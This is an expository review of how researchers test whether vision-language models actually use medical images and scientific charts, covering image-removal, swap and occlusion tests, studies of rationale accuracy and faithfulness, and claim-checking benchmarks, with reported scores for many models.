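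To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Using GPT-5.1, Asadi and colleagues compared this method with removing the image without telling the model. The model was less accurate in most categories when told the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark covering 30 academic subjects, it scored higher in 23 subjects when it wasn't told and in five when it was.

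They suspect that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the visible text, while a model that behaves as if it had an image also picks up patterns that people can't easily spot. They infer this from one model's scores, and the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, which may have affected accuracy. Whatever the cause, a designer who relies on the guessing prompt will probably overlook some of the questions that a model can answer without the image.

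Prompt wording also affects how often a model responds as if a missing image were there. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models described absent images 90–100% of the time. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a similar effect on questions about charts after the company had removed the images. GPT-5.2 attempted an answer 88.8% of the time when the prompt had strict output requirements, such as replying only with an integer, and 54% of the time when the requirements were looser. GPT-5.1 attempted an answer about 34% of the time with either prompt. A model's "mirage rate" therefore means little without the prompt used to measure it.

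### How B-Clean filters a benchmark

B-Clean is Asadi and colleagues' method for comparing models on questions that seem to need the image. It works in three main steps:

1. Run every model on the whole benchmark with the images silently removed.
2. Delete each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Run the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images.

An optional step is to train a text-only model on the deleted questions, and on the benchmark's training set if there is one, and then delete any remaining questions that model can answer. The researchers skipped this step in their own test, and the filter still removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

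| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini-2.5-Pro, before and after | Gemini-3-Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 63.5%, 22.1% | 68.8%, 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% | 81.0%, 72.8% |

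GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on the second and third benchmarks, so blind answers had affected which model looked better.

The drop in accuracy is harder to interpret because the filter also deletes good questions that a model happened to guess correctly. If three models guess at random among five options, at least one will be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), even if every question needs the image. The remaining questions are those that every model got wrong from the text alone, so they are unusually misleading. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered microscopy questions, when random guessing among five options would score 20%. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend B-Clean only for ranking the models used in the filtering.

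### Swapping one patient's radiograph for another's

Removing an image puts a model in an unusual situation, so its behaviour may not reveal how it answers when it has the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, also gave models a different radiograph while keeping the question the same. Most of their 2,548 yes-or-no questions were about whether a finding was present, and the rest were about whether a sentence from a report was accurate.

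The study tested eight systems with public weights: five vision-language models, two language models that received only the question, and one simple classifier that received only the image.

Take a radiograph that shows a pneumothorax, with the question "Is pneumothorax present in this chest X-ray?" The model correctly says yes. The researchers then show it another patient who also has a pneumothorax (a same-label swap), and the answer should stay yes. Next they show it a patient without one (an opposite-label swap), and the answer should become no. A model that always says yes passes the first swap and fails the second. A model whose answers change haphazardly may pass either by luck, so the researchers calculated rates over all the answers that were right on the original film:

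- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share that stay the same after a same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that change after an opposite-label swap.
- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is OFR − (100% − UAR). It measures how much more often answers change when the label changes than when only the patient does.

For every 100 correct answers from Gemma-4-26B, about 22 changed after a same-label swap and 54 after an opposite-label swap, which gives an SSP of about 31 points.

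| System | Accuracy on all questions | UAR | OFR | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 72.2% (findings only) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B, question only | 55.3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

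A model can answer correctly without using the image. LLaVA-Med-7B was given every radiograph and answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. MedGemma-27B outscored both without being given any radiographs. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, higher than Gemma-4-26B, but always answering yes would have scored 100%.

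The top four systems in the table did use the image, yet they kept roughly half of their correct answers when the new radiograph had the opposite label. Keeping an answer doesn't show that a system ignored the image, because the image-only classifier, which never receives the question's wording, still kept about 40% of its answers. A model can use the new radiograph and misread it. Some of the "opposite" radiographs may also not have been opposite, because the labels came from software that processed written reports.

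Averages hide large differences between findings. The four systems changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). On atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), three of the four changed fewer than 6%. A developer who tested only pneumonia would greatly overestimate how much the systems use the image.

Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced the radiographs with random noise or a photograph of a cat. When the three vision-language models that had passed the swap test answered a question about a finding, they always answered "no." Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer, with the explanation that the picture showed no chest. These scores mostly reflected each model's default answer and how many of the correct answers were "no," so the researchers relied on the swap test to classify the models.

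### When the prompt already contains the report

Swapping the image can also show whether a model is relying on other text in the prompt. In *ModaLens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma-27B 14 questions about each of 3,199 radiographs, then replaced the image, usually with an earlier or later one of the same patient. The swap changed 20.94% of the answers when the prompt left out the written report, but only 4.26% when it included the original report.

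The label for the finding changed in only about a fifth of the trials, so most answers should have stayed the same. But with the report present, answers changed no more often in those trials than in the others. A warning that the report might be wrong made almost no difference. Following the report is reasonable if the user wants a summary of it, but it is a problem if a developer gives the model an old report and treats the answer as a new reading of the film.

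### Covering the part that matters

An occlusion test hides a region instead of replacing the whole image. Lotfinia and colleagues had radiologist-drawn boxes around the finding for 452 questions. In the pneumothorax example, they would ask the question again with the box blacked out, then with a black rectangle of the same size elsewhere on the film. If the answer changes only when the box is covered, it probably depended on something inside the box.

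Covering the box changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma-4-26B's and 17.5% of Qwen3-VL-32B's. Covering a rectangle in a far corner changed between 3% and 10%, so the models were using the marked region to some extent. Higher confidence did not indicate that they had used it, since all three were, on average, slightly less confident in the correct answers that depended on the box than in those that did not.

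The systems kept most of their correct answers when researchers covered the region that supposedly justified them, but so did radiologists, which makes the result less damning. Two radiologists read 200 films, half with the finding and half without, and scored 86.0% and 82.0%. The eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. With the marked region covered, one radiologist changed 38.4% of their correct "yes" answers and the other changed 13.3%. The three vision-language models that used the image fell between them, at 20.5% to 27.7%.

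The second radiologist was surely looking at the films. The researchers had asked both readers to judge from whatever remained visible, and disease often leaves signs outside the box. A large pneumothorax, for example, can push the heart to one side. The boxes were also imprecise: one radiologist thought only 50 of the 100 covered the finding's main location. And because black rectangles appeared only on films that had the finding, a reader who noticed this could have kept answering yes. A model that gives the same answer when part of the image is covered may not be using the image, or it may be using evidence the box didn't cover.

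The gap in accuracy also needs qualification because the radiologists saw the films at more than twice the resolution in each direction. A badly chosen test would also have hidden the gap. On another 80 films, all with the finding present, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by answering yes every time, while three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%.

### Have newer models fixed this?

Asadi and colleagues tested models from 2025, and Lotfinia and colleagues tested no closed models. Gurram tested nine frontier models at the end of October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. He used software to paint over the lesion in medical images and asked the models whether the lesion was there. As a control, he painted over a patch of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion visible.

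His main measure is the share of lesions that a model marks as absent or refers to a human after an edit removes the lesion, minus the same share after the control edit. A model that does this equally often after both edits scores 0.

| Model | Claimed an erased lesion | Claimed a lesion on an unedited healthy image | Gap between the two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
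| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| MedScope-4B (Gurram's own model) | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |

The nine frontier models each reported between 41.1% and 61.6% of the erased lesions as present. But two trainee physicians, who did not know which images Gurram had edited, also reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of the edited images. The software had evidently left signs of disease in many of them, so a model that reported those signs may have been right. The physicians' readings indicated successful erasure only in the colonoscopy images, where frontier models still reported 45% of the missing polyps. That figure and the false claims on healthy images are the more convincing evidence, but both come from a preprint by a single author who was also promoting his own model.

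MedScope-4B shows that training on edited images can make a model much more responsive to their content, but such training doesn't guarantee competence. The model missed all 48 cases of pneumothorax in a new set of images, apparently because its training had included hardly any. A retrained version found 53 of 100.

Developers can also train models to detect a missing or wrong image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that such training cut the rate of mirages from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models. The trained models no longer described blank images. Most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. The training also made the models refuse some valid images.

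A task whose wording offers few clues to the answer provides more encouraging evidence. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could judge if two scans of a patient lined up. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did well, though on one version of the task the best frontier model scored 85.6% and small specialised models scored above 98%. The test did not include removing or swapping images, but it is hard to see how a model could score 85.6% without using them. The newest models can clearly use medical images, but it is uncertain how often they do so when the question already suggests an answer.

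### What a checker without expertise can learn from these tests

A lay rater can't tell whether a faint opacity is real, but can notice when a model's answer stays the same after someone changes the image. This comparison is useful because the answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes the same point about mirages that occur when an image is present, and identifies them by comparing a model's answers with and without the image.

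Suppose a model reports "a faint opacity in the lower right lung". The developer could repeat the request with no image, and then with several films that specialists have already judged clear. If the model keeps reporting the opacity, the rater has good reason to give that sentence no credit, even if it is true of the original patient. The first test needs no specialist, and a hospital archive can supply many of the labelled films needed for the second.

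If the opacity disappears from the answer when the film changes, the rater learns that something in the original image mattered. It may have been an opacity, a rib that the model mistook for one, or a clue unrelated to the lung. For example, portable X-ray machines produce a different view from the standard one, and doctors mostly use them for sicker patients, so a model could learn to report more disease for films with that view. Lotfinia and colleagues checked this by looking only at swaps between films with the same view. Most of the effect remained: the SSP of the four systems that used the image was between 16.1 and 33.5 points, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 across all swaps. The view may not explain the whole drop, because the subset contained different questions.

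An answer can depend on exactly the right region of the image and still be wrong, and a model that used the image can give faulty reasons for a correct answer. The tests are also easiest to apply to yes-or-no questions. Changing the image will alter many sentences in a full report, and somebody has to decide whether "mild haziness at the right base" is the same claim as "a faint opacity in the lower right lung". A rater who doesn't know that the base is the lowest part of the lung could get that comparison wrong.

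## Is the reasoning behind a right answer sound?

A model can use the image and reach the right answer, yet describe the image wrongly in its rationale, the written reasoning it gives with the answer. A computer can compare answers with a key in seconds, but a specialist usually has to check the rationale, so few studies have checked both.

### GPT-4V and the medical image quiz

*Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known of these studies. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4V, now an old model, on 207 questions from the Image Challenge, a multiple-choice quiz that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes for doctors. The researchers prompted the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason towards an answer, with each step in its own section so that reviewers could see where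 an error arose.

GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, and physicians without reference material scored 77.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the physicians could look things up, they scored 95.2%. For each question, a physician from the relevant specialty then judged the three sections of GPT-4V's rationale, with the journal's explanation available.

Of the model's correct answers, 35.5% had a flaw in at least one section. The model misdescribed the image in 27.2% of them, reasoned badly in 12.4% and recalled medical knowledge wrongly in 8.9%. These percentages are consistent with a total of 169 correct answers, of which 60 had a flaw and 46 misdescribed the image.

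One question showed a patient with malignant syphilis, a severe form of syphilis that causes skin sores. GPT-4V chose the right diagnosis and gave several pieces of evidence for it, but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, came from the same disease. This error didn't affect its score, which depended only on the diagnosis. However, a doctor who relied on the description might have looked for a second disease.

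On another question, about an eye condition, GPT-4V picked the right option without a sound reason for ruling out a similar-looking condition with a very different cause. A multiple-choice format hides this flaw in reasoning because a model can choose correctly without ruling out another plausible diagnosis.

Reviewers could mark a section "partially correct" for missing a minor detail, and the 35.5% appears to include those cases, so it is not a precise measure of serious error. When a second internist reviewed 34 of the questions, agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether the reasoning was correct. It was lowest, at 0.47, for the image description, where the physicians reported the most flaws.

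The physicians may also have missed flaws in the rationales. Across the nine specialties, physicians who did better on the quiz found more flaws (a rank correlation of 0.92). Each physician judged a different set of questions, so some sets may have contained more flaws. But if the lower-scoring physicians did overlook flaws, lay raters would presumably overlook many more.

### Newer models compared with radiologists

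Jin and colleagues didn't have anyone review the physicians' explanations, so their study can't show whether doctors give better reasons than the model. The CheXthought study makes that comparison for chest radiographs. Sharma and colleagues chose 300 films, half of them normal, for which they had already recorded a radiologist or trainee reasoning aloud. They had three models reason about the same films in the same format. Three attending radiologists who hadn't contributed to the recordings then rated each rationale from 1 to 5 without knowing its source.

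| Average rating | Human readers | GPT 5.2 | MedGemma 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4.81 | 4.14 | 4.13 | 3.89 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.88 | 4.19 | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| Location of findings | 4.88 | 3.79 | 4.34 | 3.50 |
| Completeness | 4.67 | 4.25 | 4.17 | 4.03 |
| Support for conclusions | 4.84 | 4.37 | 3.99 | 4.26 |

GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 trailed the human readers most on location and factual accuracy. MedGemma 1.5 located findings better than the other two models, but trailed the readers most on supporting its conclusions. Among the lowest-rated rationales, one reported a catheter that wasn't there and another put an opacity in the right lung when it was in the left. A third contradicted itself, going from "no effusion" to "suspected effusion", which a lay rater could catch from the text alone.

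Location ratings for GPT 5.2 fell from 4.20 on normal films to 3.42 on abnormal ones, and for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.07 to 2.96. The average therefore overstates how well both models locate abnormalities, since a normal film has little to locate. MedGemma 1.5 did better on abnormal films.

The humans' lead over the models is probably real, but the study may exaggerate it. CheXthought's readers referred to clinical context, such as the patient's history or earlier scans, in 55% of their rationales when the film's report included it, whereas Sharma and colleagues mention giving the models only the images. The reviewers may also have recognised dictated speech despite the blinding. A factual accuracy of 4.88 out of 5 is surprisingly high for a dataset whose readers often disagreed about pneumonia and lung opacity, perhaps because the reviewers accepted any defensible reading.

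These ratings cover rationales with both right and wrong conclusions, so they don't update the 35.5% figure. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since then.

### What kinds of errors appear

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) sorted the errors in models' reasoning by type. The first version of their benchmark has 50 difficult cases, each with one clear diagnosis and no answer options. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83%, four trainees averaged 45%, and GPT-5, the best model at the time, scored 30%.

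Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported 51% for Gemini 3 Pro through its web interface. Three runs through the programming interface averaged 57%. The difference between 51% and the trainees' 45% is only three cases out of 50, but the improvement on GPT-5 is large.

The researchers worked out their error types with radiologists and cognitive psychologists, and illustrated them with GPT-5's reasoning.

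| Type of error | Example from GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Missing a visible finding | Overlooked a ureterocele, a ballooning of the tube from the kidney where it enters the bladder |
| Reporting a finding that isn't there | Described multiple cysts in the same patient's normal kidneys |
| Putting a finding in the wrong place | Saw a cyst in the middle of the chest but not that it was inside the heart |
| Misinterpreting a finding | Noticed a raised collarbone, a sign of injury to the joint above the shoulder, but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder |
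| Stopping too early | Diagnosed a brain disorder from one abnormal area and wrote that no further explanation was needed |
| Contradicting its own findings | Described overinflated lungs, then called the radiograph normal |

They also describe biases that may contribute, such as sticking to a first guess. They don't report how often each error occurred, but they consider missed findings especially common. Their test of longer reasoning fits that view. GPT-5 scored 25% at its lowest reasoning setting and 26% at its highest, which took six times as long. If a model hasn't detected the ureterocele, thinking longer about the rest of the image is unlikely to help.

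Most of these examples ended in a wrong diagnosis, but in one published rationale, Claude Opus 4.1 reached the right diagnosis through doubtful reasoning. The scan showed a Dandy-Walker malformation, in which part of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, fails to develop and a cyst fills the space. The rationale first described an arrow on the scan as being near the corpus callosum, which joins the two halves of the brain, and suggested that this structure was thin or missing. It later described the same arrow as pointing to where the cerebellum should be. A lay rater could notice that these two descriptions of the arrow contradict each other.

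Gemini 3 Pro produced a much better rationale for a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had misdiagnosed. It located the appendix, described its swelling and ruled out five alternatives. But Datta and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the improvement and didn't rate the model's reasoning systematically.

### Scoring the parts separately

A developer can't tell from an overall rating whether a model misread the image or reasoned badly about it. *OPENMEDREASON* (Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores perception, medical knowledge and inference separately. For each question, the language model gpt-5-mini turns a reference rationale based on a published scientific article into a checklist of small claims, each assigned to one of the three parts. "There is an opacity in the lower right lung" would count as perception, "pneumonia can cause an opacity" as knowledge, and "this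 patient's fever makes pneumonia more likely" as inference.

The score for each part combines how many of the claims the model addresses and how many of those it gets right:

part score = presence × correctness

trace score = (perception + knowledge + inference) / 3

If the checklist has ten visual claims and the model addresses seven, six of them correctly, its perception score is 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6. The table shows the results, in percent, for three of the AI companies' smaller models.

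| Model | Visual claims addressed | Correct among those | Perception | Knowledge | Inference | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8 | 91.2 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 77.3 | 72.0 |
| gpt-5-mini | 67.9 | 91.1 | 61.9 | 70.8 | 80.2 | 67.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.8 | 84.2 | 52.9 | 75.1 | 73.5 | 57.3 |

Perception was the weakest part for all three, mostly because they left things out. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong on only about 9% of the visual claims it addressed, but it missed or misdescribed about 35% of everything on the checklist. A rater who checks only what the model wrote would therefore overrate it.

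The scoring doesn't penalise a model for inventing something the checklist doesn't mention, such as a catheter. The method may also favour gpt-5-mini, which helped write both the reference rationales and the checklists. An internist who reviewed 100 items judged every reference rationale faithful to its source, but that review didn't test how the models were scored.

### What happens when the earlier steps are correct

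Another way to find the weak step is to give a model the correct result of each step in turn. Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues did this in *S-Chain* (2025), using brain MRI scans of people with and without dementia. Three doctors had marked the relevant regions on about 12,000 images, described what they saw there, graded it on standard scales and given a diagnosis. The researchers trained ExGra-Med, a medical model, to produce the same four steps.

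On its own, ExGra-Med diagnosed 60.4% of the test images correctly. Giving it the coordinates of the correct regions added only about two percentage points. When it also received the doctors' descriptions of those regions, accuracy rose to 99%. The model could apparently make the right diagnosis from a good description but couldn't reliably write one, even when given the correct regions.

The 99% is less impressive than it sounds because the descriptions reveal so much about the diagnosis. One reads "No atrophy, no widening of the temporal horn of lateral ventricle", followed by a single minor change. Someone who knew that atrophy means shrinkage could guess without seeing the scan that the patient probably didn't have dementia. A test with the descriptions but no scans would show how much the scans add. All the test images also came from just nine patients.

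Accuracy also depended on how the researchers supplied the regions. It was 73% when they drew the regions on the scan and 62% when they listed the coordinates as text, so some of the difficulty may have been in matching the coordinates to places in the image.

### Does the rationale show how the model reached its answer?

A rationale can be medically correct and still have nothing to do with how the model produced its answer. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it reflects that process. Le-Duc and colleagues show how easily a model can write an unfaithful rationale. They gave GPT-4.1 the scans with the correct diagnoses and asked it to write the reasoning. For one scan, it described a lesion pressing on the left side of the brain, but the doctors had noted only a widened fissure.

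Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested faithfulness by editing models' rationales. Suppose a model is asked whether the heart is enlarged, writes that it "appears to be enlarged", and answers yes. The researchers would have another AI model change that one detail, so that the heart appears normal. They would then replace the first model's reasoning with the edited text and have that model write only the answer. If the answer changes to no, it depended on the text.

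LLaVA-Med's answers followed the edits 73.5% of the time and MedGemma's 61.6%. Rewording the rationale without changing any facts altered only 3.3% and 0.5% of answers, respectively, so the models were responding to the content of the edits. But when the researchers presented the same edited text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it only 33.3% of the time. A developer who ran only the outside-evidence test would conclude that the model mostly ignores its stated reasoning.

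The results also depended on which detail was changed. In the first test, the models' answers usually followed a change in whether a finding was present (86.0% of the time for LLaVA-Med and 74.3% for MedGemma), but they followed a switch between left and right only 17.2% and 47.4% of the time. Although the left-right figures come from only 29 and 38 questions, they suggest that the side named in a rationale is a poor guide to what the answer depends on.

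The high figure for LLaVA-Med is weaker evidence of real reasoning than it appears, because its rationales averaged 11 words and often just stated the answer. Changing "enlarged" to "normal" in such a short text is nearly the same as changing the answer. The edits also can't show why the model wrote the original text. The model may already have been likely to answer "yes" before it wrote anything, and then written a rationale that fit.

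An answer that follows from the rationale may still depend little on the image. In the swap tests by Lotfinia and colleagues, a version of LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question, whichever radiograph it received. When Bhowal and Mahanta replaced the image with a grey square, MedGemma followed edited evidence 68.3% of the time, up from 55.9% with the image. Their study covers two small models and yes-or-no questions, so larger models may behave differently, and no medical expert checked the edits. For now, a rater should read a rationale as a set of claims to check against the image, not as a record of how the model reached its answer.

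### Do flawed explanations matter if the answers are right?

Radiologists can sometimes tell at a glance that a mammogram is abnormal without being able to mark the suspicious spot, and their judgement is still useful. By the same argument, a model that gives right answers for wrong stated reasons may be good enough. This seems largely correct for a tool that only answers yes or no and has been tested on patients like those it will be used on. The developer could hide the rationale and rely on the measured accuracy.

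A right answer is less convincing if the model will face new kinds of cases. Models answer some quiz questions correctly by using clues in the wording or the answer options, but a patient's scan comes with no answer options. A false description of the image alongside a right answer suggests that the model may have used such a clue. This is weak evidence, because the description may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

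None of these studies tested whether answers with flawed rationales are more likely to fail on new images. The closest evidence is from Le-Duc and colleagues, who trained ExGra-Med in two ways and tested it on new patients. It scored 49.4% after training on diagnoses alone and 60.4% after training on the doctors' full reasoning. Four other models also improved, by 2.9 to 13.5 points. Learning the intermediate steps seems to help, though the test had only nine patients.

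An error in the rationale matters when people act on it, even if the answer is right. "Pleural effusion" may count as a right answer even if the rationale puts the fluid on the wrong side of the chest, but a doctor who drains the fluid needs to know the side. The doctor would normally check the radiograph first, whereas a patient who uploads one to a chatbot can't check the rationale against the image.

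Training can also preserve false descriptions if it rewards only the final answer. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Baghbanzadeh and colleagues used, has the model write several responses to each question and compares each one with the rest of its group. In the standard version, the training signal for a response is:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and five of eight responses are right. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each right response gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. Training then makes all the text in a right response more likely. If one of the five mentions a catheter that isn't in the image, that sentence gets the same advantage as the rest of the response.

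Over many questions, training will still tend to favour accurate descriptions if, say, they lead to the right answer 90% of the time and false ones 60% of the time. But if the wording of a question reveals the answer, both kinds of description may lead to the right answer 90% of the time, and the reward no longer distinguishes them. So developers have a reason to remove questions that a model can answer without the image before training.

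Training could also reward the rationale itself, but someone would have to check it. The S-Chain annotations took about 2,100 hours of expert labour, or roughly ten minutes per image, for a single disease. An automatic checklist like OpenMedReason's would take much less labour, but a model could learn to cover every item while inventing other findings without penalty. Lay raters could at least penalise contradictions and miscounts, as when GPT-4V described three CT images in a quiz question that had only two.

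## Who can check a claim about a scientific figure or chart?

Many claims about charts are easier to check than claims about radiographs, because the numbers behind a chart often still exist in a file. A radiograph has no such file behind it, so people who disagree about an opacity usually have only the same image to look at. The exceptions are mostly claims about what a result means, because scientists use charts to argue for conclusions that go beyond the plotted numbers.

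### Three false claims about one bar chart

Suppose a bar chart compares the number of bacteria in dishes after a day of no treatment, drug A or drug B. Each bar averages three dishes. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the number by ten, and it runs from 1,000 to 1,000,000 bacteria per millilitre. The untreated bar reaches 1,000,000. Drug A's bar ends halfway between 10,000 and 100,000, and drug B's ends at 10,000. A model describes the chart and makes three mistakes.

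| False claim | Kind of claim | What is wrong | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About 55,000 bacteria per millilitre remained with drug A." | Reading a value | Halfway up a logarithmic step is about 32,000 | The axis, and knowledge of how it works |
| "Drug A halved the number of bacteria compared with no treatment." | Comparing conditions | The bar is half as tall, but the number is 97% lower | Both bars and the axis |
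| "Drug A killed most of the bacteria." | Drawing a conclusion | The dishes started with about 30,000 per millilitre, so the drug seems only to have stopped growth | The starting number, which is not on the chart |

A lay rater could check the first claim with a ruler and this formula, where f is how far the bar extends from the lower mark towards the upper one:

value = lower mark × (upper mark / lower mark)ᶠ

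For drug A, that is 10,000 × 10^0.5, or about 32,000. To check the second claim, the rater does the same calculation for two bars and divides the results. Neither check requires any biology. Measuring the chart would not expose the third claim. The rater has to realise that a low count can mean either that bacteria died or that they never multiplied, and then look for the starting number. A microbiologist would probably do this at once, but a lay rater probably wouldn't.

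Lay readers can check some claims in obscure fields just by reading values off a chart. *M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from astrophysics, in which the "L2 norm of the Hamiltonian constraint" falls from above 10⁻⁶ at the start to below 10⁻⁶ after ten milliseconds. Few people know what that quantity is, but anyone who can read the axis can check the two values. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, gave the right verdict without mentioning them. It relied on the general idea that the quantity converges to zero, which the caption already stated.

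Other claims mix the three kinds. In another example from Ansari and colleagues, the claim is that a CT scan eight months after one dose of chemotherapy shows stable disease. A lay rater can see from the dates in the caption that the two scans are eight months apart. A radiologist would have to judge whether the disease is stable, and no one could tell from the caption or the scans how many doses the patient had. Raters must still give one verdict on the whole sentence in the rating form.

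### How researchers test claim checking

Papers rarely contain claims that their own figures contradict, so benchmark designers usually alter true claims to get false ones. *MuSciClaims* (Lal, Kashi and colleagues, 2025) collected 505 claims from physics, chemistry and biology papers, and annotators rewrote each one to make it false. They reversed a direction or a comparison, changed a number, or attached the wrong inference to a correct observation. Each original claim was also paired with an unrelated figure from the same paper, which gave 1,515 items in three equal classes: supported, contradicted and neutral.

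*SciVer* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 3,000 claims, half of them false, drawn from computer science papers. Many require the checker to combine a chart with a table or a paragraph. *Can Multimodal Foundation Models Understand Schematic Diagrams?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a related benchmark, MISS-QA, with 1,500 questions about the box-and-arrow diagrams that explain methods in AI papers. In MISS-QA, the model has to write an answer rather than judge a claim.

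M2-Verify is far larger, with 469,264 claims about figures from medicine and 16 other fields. AI models did most of the work of building it, extracting the claims, altering some, writing the explanations and filtering out weak items.

| Benchmark | People who wrote or checked items | Agreement | Human score | Best model in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSciClaims | Graduate students with limited knowledge of the fields | 100% that the altered claims contradict the originals | None in the main results | 0.72 F1 (o3 and o4-mini) |
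| SciVer | 18 computer science graduate students, in their own subfields | 94.0% on labels | 93.8% (two people, 40 claims) | 77.7% (o4-mini) |
| MISS-QA | 16 published AI researchers, in their own fields | A second researcher resolved differences | 89.0% (two people, 50 questions) | 78.3% (o4-mini) |
| M2-Verify | 92 online workers with graduate degrees | 79.6% in general science, 65.4% in medicine | None | 70.4% in general science, 77.5% in medicine |

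F1 combines the share of items in a class that a model finds with how often it is right when it names that class. Random guessing on MuSciClaims would score about 0.33.

### What counts as an expert

Each of SciVer's annotators had published at least two peer-reviewed papers in the subfield they worked on and had two hours of individual training. Wang and colleagues chose them after a preliminary study suggested that crowd workers often lacked the necessary knowledge. When two annotators disagreed about a label, a third decided.

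M2-Verify's 92 "domain experts" were matched much more loosely to the claims they checked. The researchers recruited them on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies, and paid them about $14 an hour. Those checking medical claims needed a graduate degree in medicine, nursing or health sciences, so a nurse could have judged a claim about a brain scan. Those checking other claims needed a graduate degree in any area of science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so an engineer could have judged a claim about gravity.

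In a blind test, two of these workers judged each of 200 claims from the figure and caption. Ansari and colleagues call the resulting agreement "substantial" in both areas. That is hard to accept for medicine. If both workers answered "supported" half the time and "refuted" the other half, they would agree on 50% of claims by chance, and 65.4% agreement would mean a kappa of only 0.31. (The form also let them say that they couldn't verify the claim, so the true figure may be slightly higher.)

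The workers approved more of the medical labels when they could see them. They checked 1,295 claims, one worker per claim, with the benchmark's answer on the screen, and accepted 84.9% of the medical answers. Ansari and colleagues attribute the difference to an easier task. But if two people each matched the label 84.9% of the time, with independent errors, they would have agreed on about 74% of claims in the blind test, and the actual figure was 65.4%. Some workers may have deferred to the answer they saw. The workers also rejected about a fifth of the general-science labels, so a model that scored well above 80% on that part of the benchmark might be reproducing the quirks of the models used to build it.

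The perfect agreement on MuSciClaims means less than it seems to, because the three annotators judged whether each altered claim in a sample contradicted the original, which people can do without understanding the figure. The researchers had also told the annotators to avoid alterations that needed more subject knowledge than they had, so the benchmark probably has fewer of the subtle false conclusions that only a specialist would notice.

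Lal and colleagues write that they couldn't get the models' reasoning checked at scale because even a PhD student or a professor couldn't do it for all the fields in their sample. An ecologist, for example, can't easily judge an argument about cell biology.

### What the models got wrong

Most models in the MuSciClaims test labelled too many claims as supported. When GPT-4o had to give a verdict without reasoning first, it correctly labelled 93% of the supported claims but only 23% of the contradicted ones. Only 43% of the claims it labelled as supported actually were, so most of these verdicts would have misled a rater who relied on them. The reasoning model o4-mini correctly labelled 57% of the contradicted claims.

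Lal and colleagues sorted 100 of o3's mistakes by cause. The model missed or misread something in the figure in 23 cases, and read the data correctly but drew the wrong inference in another 23. A lack of subject knowledge explained 27, and 17 came from giving too much weight to the caption or to the figure. A careful lay rater might catch many of the missed or misread details but would have trouble with the mistakes caused by a lack of subject knowledge.

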